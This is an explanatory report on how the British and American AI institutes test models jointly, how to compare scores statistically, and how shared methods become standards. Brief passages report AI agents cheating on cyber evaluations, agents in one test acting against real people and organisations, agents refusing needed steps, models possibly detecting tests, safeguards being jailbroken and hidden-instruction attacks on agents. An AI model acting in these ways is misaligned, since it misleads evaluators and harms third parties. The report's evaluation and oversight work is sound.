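Once both institutes have access, they have to agree on what to test. In both 2024 tests they examined hacking, biology and software development, and they also tested the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Kimi K3 they examined only cyber capabilities, which takes less time than testing several subjects. CAISI's own 2025 evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also covered software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, NIST reported.

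The institutes can split the subjects, so that one tests the model on biology and the other on hacking. This takes the fewest resources, but neither institute checks the other's results. If both run identical tasks, they can check each other's results directly, but this takes the most resources. In 2024 the institutes compromised by both testing hacking and software development, each with its own tasks.

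It is harder to tell which institute did what in 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (CAISI, 2026) presents the test results under both institutes' names. The charts are credited to CAISI, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* attributes the analysis of trends over time to CAISI alone.

### Running the tasks

Many of the tasks are for agents, which are models that can use software tools and work through a problem in many steps. The result depends partly on which tools the testers give the agent, how many attempts they allow and how much text they let it process. In 2026 UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed both the capability it measured and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. Two institutes with different limits could therefore get different scores for the same model.

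Shared software helps institutes test a model together. UK AISI offers Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. A team can send a partner a test that the partner can run, instead of a description of it.

Testers also need to read what the agent did, because it may reach a correct answer without using the skill they meant to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

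Containing the agent is a more serious problem. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then resumed most of its work around 1 October. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had tightened control of internet access, started to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. Such an accident also affects partners, because a joint test cannot go ahead while one institute has paused its part of the work.

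### Comparing results, hearing from the developer and publishing

Testers usually run the same tasks on older or rival models to help interpret a score. So far, the institutes have mostly avoided the statistical question of whether scores from two laboratories are comparable, publishing their figures side by side instead.

The developer normally sees the findings before the public does. It can point out errors, fix weaknesses and ask the testers to leave out trade secrets. It may also try to soften the conclusions. METR disclosed that, for Mythos 5.1, its staff wrote a first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text. Like METR, a government institute that depends on the developer for access to its next model has a reason to soften its criticism.

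The Kimi K3 report contains no response from Moonshot and no mention of an agreement with the company. The institutes published it one week after the model's release. The 2024 reports came out about four weeks after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released and two weeks after o1 was. In all three cases, people were already using the model when the results came out.

### The joint tests of 2024

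By October 2024, UK AISI had "begun to operationalise joint testing" with its American counterpart. The institutes published their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and their report on o1 on 18 December.

The Americans tested hacking with 40 public challenges. The British used 47, 15 public and 32 private, and sorted them by difficulty. The table gives their main scores, with the British figures for apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks.

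| Cyber tests | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American institute | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British institute | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

In both joint evaluations, the institutes disagreed about whether the new model was the best. Claude scored slightly below its strongest rival in the American tests and above it in the British ones. o1 scored above its strongest rival in the American tests and below it in the British ones, by larger margins.

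The two teams' results may differ without either having made a mistake, because they used different tasks and small numbers of them. With 40 challenges, each is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the gap the American team found between Claude and its rival was a single challenge. Someone who had read only the American report on o1 would probably have concluded that it was the best model at hacking at the time. The British results give good reason to doubt that, and one institute working alone would not have produced both sets of results.

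The results for software were closer. In American tests of how well a model could improve other AI models, Claude made 57% of the possible improvement, against 48% for the best comparison model. In British software engineering tasks, it succeeded 66% of the time, against 64%. Both institutes also found they could often get past the safeguards in the version of Claude they tested.

The institutes described all these findings as preliminary. They had worked for a short time with limited resources, and a more patient tester might have found the models capable of more. They did not claim to have shown that either model was safe.

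In 2025 the institutes turned to testing safeguards, again through voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Testers reported weaknesses privately to the companies, which then strengthened their systems. This had a more direct effect than a table of scores, because the developers could fix problems as they heard about them.

### What the institutes tested together in 2026

Kimi K3 is the only 2026 model that the British and American institutes are known to have tested jointly. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI had intended to test the model after the weights were published, as with other open-weight models, but the joint report came out on 23 July. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, so they gave up some detail to report sooner.

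CAISI and UK AISI first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

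The institutes also used a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. This one has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times.

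Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is enough to show that it can attack a small, poorly defended network without human help once somebody has given it access. The institutes were cautious about concluding more than this because nobody was defending their network, the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a path through the network. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber capability was also less certain than those for other models because it came from ExploitBench alone.

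The comparison was also slightly uneven. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, while Kimi K3 still had its own. Those safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks, so the difference probably had little effect. Switching off safeguards on a closed model normally requires help from its developer, so a test of a Chinese model that anyone could use may have depended on American companies' willingness to help.

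UK AISI published its other cyber reports of 2026, including those on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, under its name alone. In December it published a cyber test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and there is no sign that CAISI took part in that test either.

The two institutes appear to have published only two joint reports on models they tested before release, both about two years old. The more recent one, on o1, came out in December 2024. The institutes may have worked together privately since then, or given their findings only to the developers.

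### Is it worth testing together?

Testing a model together lets two institutes share the cost. In 2026 both institutes assessed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro separately, when they could have built the tests once and spent the time saved on another model. However, sharing the cost conflicts with the other main benefit of joint testing, a second check on the results. The 2024 tests were informative because both teams did the work in different ways. If one institute tests a model and the other only reads the results, they save money but may both miss the same mistake.

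Developers might also prefer a single request. When Scale AI announced its partnership with the American institute, it promoted the idea that companies could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. Scale had a commercial interest, since companies would take the tests through Scale. The idea is sensible, but Microsoft still had to make two agreements in 2026. A single request would work only if the institutes accepted each other's results or one contract covered both.

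Until then, joint testing can mean more work for a developer, which may have to set up access for two teams, answer two sets of questions and trust two organisations to protect an unreleased model. Testers who get a couple of weeks, as METR did, also cannot spend much of that time agreeing a plan with colleagues in another country. The institutes were able to test Kimi K3 quickly because they tested less.

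The biggest drawback of joint pre-release testing is that both institutes need the developer's consent, which is mainly a problem for the British. Since September 2026 it has been clear that the White House can influence the developer's decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can no longer count on early access. They want it to do more work that does not require such access, such as supporting Britain's private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI systems do. But they also credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and later work could not easily replace those tests.

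Open-weight models avoid the problem of consent, which may be why the institutes chose one for their joint test in 2026. However, nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them, so a warning from the institutes can help defenders prepare but cannot stop attackers from getting the model.

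## How can two institutes tell whether their measurements agree?

When two institutes publish different scores for the same model, one of them may have made a mistake, they may have measured different things, or the gap may be due to chance. To tell which, a reader needs to know how each institute ran its test and how much its score would probably have changed if it had run the test again. Evaluators have often left out this estimate of variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that AI developers usually put the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether chance could explain the lead.

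### Why the same model gets different scores

Testers make many small choices that can change a score even when the model stays the same. *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July, covers most of these choices.

Two institutes may get different results from the same model because they word the prompt differently. A model may misread an instruction or refuse a request, then do the task when the tester rephrases it. An agent will also fail a task it could otherwise solve if the test environment lacks a program it needs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests searching the test logs for errors such as "command not found". Staff of UK AISI and CAISI wrote this guide with several outside researchers.

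The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a score. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task one time in five. It will score about 20% with one attempt at each task, and about 67% if the tester allows five attempts and counts any success.

Language models also choose their words partly at random. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but answers still vary somewhat at a temperature of zero, partly because of how the company running the model processes requests in batches.

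Two institutes may not have tested exactly the same model. Companies that host the same model may set different limits on how much text it handles, or round off its weights to save computing power. A lower limit or rounded weights can make the model less capable, and the difference may not show up in an average score.

Finally, the answers have to be marked. A simple program can check a number, but another language model, known as a judge, usually marks longer answers. Judges with different instructions may mark the same answer differently. The language of the test affects both the model's answers and the judge's marking, so a score in English may be a poor guide to scores in Korean or Kiswahili.

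### Repeatability, reproducibility, uncertainty and validity

Metrologists have separate words for these problems. Repeatability is how closely a laboratory's results match when it repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely the results match when another laboratory runs the test with its own staff and equipment. Uncertainty is usually expressed as a range around a result, and the true value probably lies within that range. Validity is whether the test measures what the testers intend.

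A bathroom scale that always reads a kilogram too high is repeatable but wrong, and comparing it with another scale won't reveal the error if both have the same fault.

Two institutes can also agree on a score and both misinterpret it. Dubois and colleagues ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, ten times and got surprisingly low scores. When they read the records, they found that the agent had sometimes refused to take key steps because it considered them "too dangerous". The scores therefore reflected the model's refusals as well as its hacking skill. A second laboratory running the same test would probably have got the same misleading result. The team first searched for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the models refused in too many different ways for a keyword search to find every case.

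### A worked example

Suppose a model completes 62 of 100 tasks at one institute and 71 of 100 different tasks of the same kind at another. The 9-point gap looks large.

The institutes first need to know how much each score could vary by luck. With another 100 tasks from the same large pool, the model would have done slightly better or worse. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, Miller gives it as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of successes and *n* is the number of tasks:

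- First institute: √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 4.9 points
- Second institute: √(0.71 × 0.29 / 100) ≈ 4.5 points
- Difference between them: √(4.9² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so here it runs from about −4 to +22 points. The interval includes zero, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the two tests were equivalent, a gap of 9 points or more would still occur about 18% of the time.

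However, the institutes can't conclude that their measurements agree, because the interval also includes a gap of 20 points. To show agreement, they would have to decide how large a gap they could tolerate and then run enough tasks to rule out a larger one. If they could tolerate 5 points, they would need nearly 700 tasks each, even if their scores were identical.

Detecting a real gap also takes a lot of tasks. Suppose the true scores are 62% and 71%, and the institutes want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. Each institute then needs about

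*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.09² ≈ 430 tasks.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% power. In 2024 the American and British institutes ran hacking tests with 40 and 47 tasks, about a tenth of this size.

The institutes can save effort by using the same tasks and comparing the results pair by pair. Suppose they both run the same 100 tasks and get the same totals as before:

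| | Success at second institute | Failure at second institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at first institute | 55 | 7 | 62 |
| Failure at first institute | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The institutes got the same result on 77 tasks, so the whole gap comes from the other 23. Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error of the difference from 6.6 to 4.7 points, and the number of tasks needed from about 430 to about 215. With only 100 tasks, the interval still just includes zero. The reduction from pairing depends on how often the two institutes get the same result, and there would be none if their results were unrelated. Miller recommends pairing for comparisons of two models, which often do badly on the same questions. Results from one model tested in two laboratories should usually match even more closely.

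Pairing also answers a narrower question than how well a model performs in general. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of NIST AI 800-3, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in a particular test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in the first but not in the second. Benchmark accuracy is enough for institutes that only want to know whether they run tests in the same way. If they want to tell ministers how good a model is at hacking in general, they need generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error.

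Related tasks make the comparison even less precise. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five, with each group built around one software flaw, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference rises from 6.6 to about 11.5 points, and each institute needs about 1,300 tasks instead of 430. Real tests show effects of about this size or larger. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in several languages.

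Running each task several times reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but the variation from the choice of tasks remains. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, a second attempt at each task cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds in total. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make the overall estimate less precise.

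All these figures assume that the two sets of tasks are equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings and how hard the questions were for the models. Two institutes that each write 100 "intermediate" tasks may therefore end up with tests of different difficulty, and adding more tasks would not fix this.

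### What the joint testing exercises found

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, meant mainly to improve methods. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined all three in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found no later exercise by October 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Institutes that ran models | Disagreement between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | – |
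| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in the language tests | Five kinds of harm in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia | Up to 18.9%, depending on language |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models in the fraud and leakage tests | Fraud and data leakage in nine languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU AI Office | 15% to 41%, depending on the judge |

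The pilot tested Meta's Llama model and fulfilled the promise Britain and the United States made in April 2024. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three institutes called it a "proof-of-concept" for cross-border testing. The American institute ran the benchmark in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

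*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise, which was much larger and involved institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They began with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They produced more than 6,000 translations into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

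The judge was a bigger problem. It disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. All the languages scored within roughly 10 to 15% of English, so in some languages the marking errors were as large as the differences the institutes wanted to study. In the most common error, a model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. The institutes therefore used the human marks for their main results.

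Human grading was not perfectly repeatable either. Reviewers occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Translation could also make a question invalid. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, and one of the copyright prompts concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so complying with the prompt was no longer wrong.

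Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia then repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing arrangements. This was the closest the exercise came to checking reproducibility, but the executive summary doesn't give a figure for how well the results matched. The institutes also checked repeatability by running the English tests three times and the Japanese ones twice, and considered the results consistent enough. The published results still come from a single run in each language, though Vij and colleagues recommend several runs.

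In the agent exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe 158 fraud and leakage tasks, which the institutes translated into eight languages. The institutes used two judges instead of one, a lesson from the multilingual exercise. In some simulated tools from existing benchmarks, a language model made up the responses, so an agent could do the same thing twice and see different results. The institutes replaced these with fixed responses written by hand, which made the test less flexible but more repeatable.

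Agents are harder to grade than chatbots. If a user asks an agent to find a fake passport, the agent should refuse. If a user asks it to read a harmless file that contains a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, it should ignore the instruction and still do the job, so an outright refusal counts as a failure. The grader has to follow every step the agent took. According to Adan and colleagues, automated judges and people disagreed on 15% to 41% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

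Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks to the agent exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. The records may be incomplete, and the two institutes may have preferred their roles.

This division of labour is a sensible way to share work, but it limits what the exercises can show about reproducibility. When one institute runs the model and the others mark its answers, they learn whether their graders agree, but not whether a second laboratory would have obtained the same answers. Only the repeat runs can show that, and there were few of them.

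### What the Network agreed in July 2026

The Network's guidance turns many of these lessons into advice for outside evaluators, and much of it builds on American work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, at the end of January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing and running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. In February, the Network agreed a preliminary list of good practices, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) noted that the list reflected many of CAISI's efforts.

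The Network recommends that evaluators decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test. They should run each task several times, report the uncertainty, and check a sample of the automated judge's scores against human ones. They should also keep full records, including the version of the model, the company hosting it, the settings, the code, and whether the safeguards were on. A second institute would need this information to repeat the test or explain a different result.

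Two institutes comparing measurements should always use the same marking criteria and the same graders. Whether to keep prompts and settings the same is harder to decide. Using an identical prompt for every model makes the results easy to compare, but the prompt may suit some models better than others. If the institutes instead adjust the prompt to get the best out of each model, they learn more about what it can do, but part of the score then reflects the testers' skill. The Network leaves the choice to the evaluator, depending on the purpose of the test.

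Testers who adjust prompts may also end up with one that happens to suit the particular questions they are using. The Network therefore suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for adjustments and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score. This is sound advice, but an institute would need about 1,400 to 2,200 tasks in total to have 430 for the final score. The Network adds that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

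The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It excludes tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and most of the special problems of testing agents, all of which are close to the centre of what UK AISI and CAISI do. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it can help two institutes run similar tests but not judge whether a 9-point gap matters.

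Some questions remain open even within its scope. The Network has not settled whether less resource-intensive versions of a test are acceptable, or what evaluators should do first when they lack the resources to do everything. Nobody can reliably tell whether a model has silently recognised a test and changed its behaviour. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

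### New measurement work at NIST and the National Physical Laboratory

NIST is also trying to reduce disagreement by having one body run the tests, through its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026. Developers can volunteer their models. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), NIST supplies the data, measures and scoring. The test data stay in a closed environment, so developers can't train their models on them. Using a single laboratory removes most of the differences that arise between laboratories, but it can't show whether another laboratory would get the same result.

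The programme is also only loosely related to the work of the national AI institutes. A different part of NIST runs it, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None concerns hacking or weapons. For now, the programme is more useful to a pair of institutes as an example of how to keep shared test data secret.

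Another NIST project may make results harder to compare. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, published in August, that helps organisations design evaluations around their own needs. A hospital may well learn more from its own test than from a general benchmark, but if every organisation designs its own test, fewer scores will be comparable.

ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the British government has given the National Physical Laboratory £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement. The centre will help companies and researchers develop and test assurance tools, which check whether an AI system is trustworthy. Its announced purpose is to help such tools reach the market, with no mention of comparing British results with American ones. The funding is less than a sixth of UK AISI's annual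 budget. Still, the centre gives NIST a British counterpart with a similar background, and the National Physical Laboratory is the obvious British candidate if the two governments ever want specialists to find out why their institutes' scores differ.

### Can AI testing work like physical measurement?

Physical laboratories have a shared reference for their measurements, which AI institutes lack. From 1889 to 2019, a laboratory could trace its kilogram to a metal cylinder kept near Paris, and the kilogram is now defined by a constant of nature. Laboratories can also send the same weight between countries and compare their readings.

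There is no standard unit of hacking ability. A score of 62% describes a model's performance on certain tasks under certain conditions, and 62% on another test may mean something quite different. There is no agreed reference model either. Companies change or withdraw their models, so an institute may no longer be able to check last year's result on the same model. A benchmark also stops being informative once all the best models score close to 100%, or once its questions are in the training data.

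These are good reasons not to expect the precision of physics, but comparison is still possible. Two institutes mainly need to know whether they would get the same result for the same model, which doesn't require a universal unit. They could agree on a protocol, choose several hundred reference tasks and run them on an open-weight model. Because anyone can keep a copy of such a model, it won't change unless the institutes change it. If one institute's scores were consistently five points higher, both would know, before testing anything new, that their set-ups differed. The joint exercises have already used open-weight models, so the institutes have most of what they would need.

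Exam boards face a similar problem, since mathematical ability has no unit and they set new papers every year. One solution is to repeat some questions and use them to put different papers on the same scale. The statistical methods in NIST AI 800-3 could help institutes do something similar, because these methods estimate the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each AI model. Two institutes could then share some tasks, keep the rest private and still compare results.

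A reference model would need replacing fairly often. An old one might score zero on every difficult task in both laboratories, and those matching scores wouldn't show whether the laboratories would measure a stronger model the same way. The institutes could run the old and new reference models side by side for a while to keep the link to earlier results. They would also have to keep checking validity separately, because any mistakes in a shared protocol will affect both laboratories' results.

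## How does joint work become a technical standard?

When two institutes agree on a way to test models, only they have to follow it. A technical standard has to work for people who had no part in writing it, so many more people must agree to it first. The institutes control only the early stages of reaching that agreement.

### The route from a shared method to a standard

Suppose UK AISI and CAISI develop a test of whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The table shows how their test could become an international standard. The committee in charge would be ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which writes AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

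| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shared method | Both institutes run the same test | The two institutes |
| Published guidance | An institute publishes a draft, collects comments and revises it | The institute that publishes it |
| Proposal | A national standards body asks SC 42 to start a project | SC 42's member countries, by ballot |
| Draft standard | Experts from the member countries write and revise the text | The member countries, by ballot |
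| Use | Buyers put the standard in contracts, or regulators refer to it | Each buyer, regulator or legislature |

The institutes can produce guidance without anyone else's approval. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, is a draft with a 90-day comment period. Foreigners can comment on such drafts. Sugimura, as head of the Japanese committee that follows SC 42's work, sent NIST suggestions on its draft AI Risk Management Framework (*Response to NIST Request for Public Comment*, 2022). A partner country can therefore influence American guidance long before any international vote.

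The institutes lose control when somebody proposes an international standard, because only countries vote in SC 42. A national standards body represents each country: the British Standards Institution (BSI) for the UK, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the US and the Standards Council of Canada for Canada. SC 42's parent committee works in the same way. The papers for its May meeting in São Paulo list countries as members and the European Commission as a liaison organisation, which can contribute but not vote (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). UK AISI can send experts to the BSI committee that settles the British position, and CAISI can do the same in the US, but those experts have to persuade the other committee members, who include people from companies and universities.

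Under ISO's rules, a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the countries voting, and in a large committee at least five must also promise to supply experts. The finished draft again needs two-thirds in favour, with no more than a quarter of the votes against. Two institutes that persuade their own national standards bodies bring only two votes. Britain and its partners could probably supply the five countries between them, which is one practical use for a set of bilateral agreements.

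No single country can block the others. At an October 2024 meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported nine more months of work on a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, despite the UK's objection.

An institute can therefore propose an international standard through its national body, but can't adopt one. This limit makes sense because World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If two institutes could adopt a standard by themselves, they would in effect be writing regulations for countries that had no say.

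The drawback is that ISO standards usually take about three years to develop. The extension moved the taxonomy's planned publication to April 2027. The British and American institutes reported on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and that model was obsolete long before a project begun that month could have produced a standard.

Some standards bodies are faster. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, and ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on it that April. This took months instead of years because an ETSI committee can approve a specification without a vote by countries, though the result carries less weight than a full international standard.

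A published standard is voluntary, but customers and laws can give companies a reason to follow it. A hospital might require its suppliers to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company meets certain requirements if it follows the European standards that the Commission has listed for them. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can give a standard that kind of force.

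### Crosswalks between national frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework to those of another. Two governments can make one without changing either framework or going to a standards body, so it is the quickest way to connect their guidance. Most of NIST's crosswalks start from its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides a company's work on AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

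NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute completed two crosswalks in 2024. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* compares terms such as "reliability" and "robustness". NIST's *Crosswalk 2* covers 39 topics in the American framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The entry on adversarial attacks comes to this:

| Topic | NIST framework | Japanese guidelines | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Govern 4.1, Manage 4.1, Measure 2.7 | Appendix 4.A.P-5.ii, Appendix 5.A.U-5.i | Both treat attacks as a risk. NIST also stresses red teaming, in which testers attack the system on purpose. |

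A company that already follows the Japanese guidelines can see from this row of the crosswalk that an American customer may also expect red teaming. It can then look up three short passages instead of reading the whole American framework. Without the crosswalk, every company working in both countries would have to match the two documents itself.

The crosswalk lists a notable difference on only six of the 39 topics, but the two frameworks may still differ in detail on the others. According to a footnote, "no differences noted" means only that the reviewers identified no major conceptual difference. Two frameworks that both call for human oversight, but in very different amounts, could therefore still be marked this way.

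Crosswalks can also leave out technical tests. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) runs AI Verify, which combines a list of good practices with software for testing AI systems. NIST and IMDA matched it to the American framework in October 2023. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes this as the first such exercise that either government had completed with another. FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* points out that the two agencies matched the practices but not the technical tests, because NIST's framework has no testing software. So a company can't use the crosswalk to find out whether a Singaporean test score would satisfy an American customer.

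A later version by NIST (2025) covers generative AI and matches codes without comment. One Singaporean item, Accountability 9.10.1, is matched to 19 different American actions. A company that has addressed that item can't assume it has carried out all 19.

NIST's public list, *Crosswalk Documents*, states that including a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other. A crosswalk also does not entitle a company to have its work accepted abroad. The list includes frameworks from Singapore, Japan and South Korea, but none from Britain or Canada.

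Crosswalks also go out of date. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its framework, now called the SI Risk Management Framework. The four functions remain, so the broad matches may still hold, but somebody will have to recheck the detailed ones.

Matching national frameworks to one international standard would reduce this work. Eight countries would need 28 crosswalks to connect every pair, but only eight if each matched its framework to the same standard. NIST's list already includes a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk. That crosswalk matches NIST's "Govern" function to clauses on leadership, responsibilities and resources, among others. But a company comparing Japan's framework with Singapore's would then rely on two approximate matches instead of one.

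### What Britain and Canada plan

Under the standards priority of their renewed partnership of October 2026, the British and Canadian governments will work on interoperable standards to allow "recognition and broad uptake" of suitable AI security practices, according to the Cabinet Office. They will also identify priority areas for later cooperation on common international standards.

Standards can be interoperable without being identical. Britain and Canada could each keep their own, as long as each country gave companies credit for following the other's. A Canadian bank, for example, might accept a British supplier's proof that it restricts access to its model's weights, without asking for a second audit.

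The governments plan to recognise security practices, which is easier than recognising test results. An auditor can check who has access to a set of weights without knowing how good the model is at hacking. But the announcement doesn't name a standard, a standards body or a deadline, and it doesn't say who would do the recognising. The ETSI specification seems an obvious place to start, since it grew out of a British code. The governments have so far promised only to choose topics for common international standards.

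### What mutual recognition of test results would require

Under mutual recognition, an organisation in one country accepts a test result from another without repeating the test. Experience with physical measurement shows that this takes a lot of work.

Since 1999, national measurement institutes, including NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, have had an arrangement for recognising each other's calibration certificates. They measure the same objects and publish the results with their uncertainties, and experts from other institutes review each laboratory's claims. A public database lists what each institute can measure and how accurately. A British manufacturer can therefore have an instrument calibrated at home and use the certificate abroad.

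A similar system covers ordinary testing laboratories. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, uses the standard ISO/IEC 17025 to check whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. The laboratory may also have to test samples whose correct values it doesn't know. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect each other, so that a customer who trusts one has reason to trust the rest. NIST runs one of the American accreditation programmes.

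These arrangements establish that a result is credible, but a regulator may still refuse to accept it. For some products, governments have therefore agreed to accept each other's tests. Britain and the United States signed such an agreement in 2019, covering products including telecommunications equipment. Under it, a British laboratory can test a device against American rules and the American regulator will accept the result, so the two countries don't need the same rules.

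AI has some of these parts:

| Requirement | Physical products | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Common method | Detailed test standards | General guidance from the Network, but no agreed protocol for measuring any one dangerous capability |
| Accredited testers | Accreditation for particular tests | Accredited certification of how companies manage AI, but apparently no accreditation for testing dangerous capabilities |
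| Checks between laboratories | Regular comparisons using the same object or sample | Three joint testing exercises, with few repeat runs |
| Legal rule | Agreements between governments for some products | None in the published agreements between institutes |

The most detailed proposal addresses the lack of accredited testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or buy from testers they have chosen. That is an exaggeration, since UK AISI and CAISI also test models, but most testing does work that way. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay them from voluntary company fees, and assign them to companies, so that a developer could no longer pick a lenient one. The system would be American, but foreign governments would also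 find its auditors' results easier to trust.

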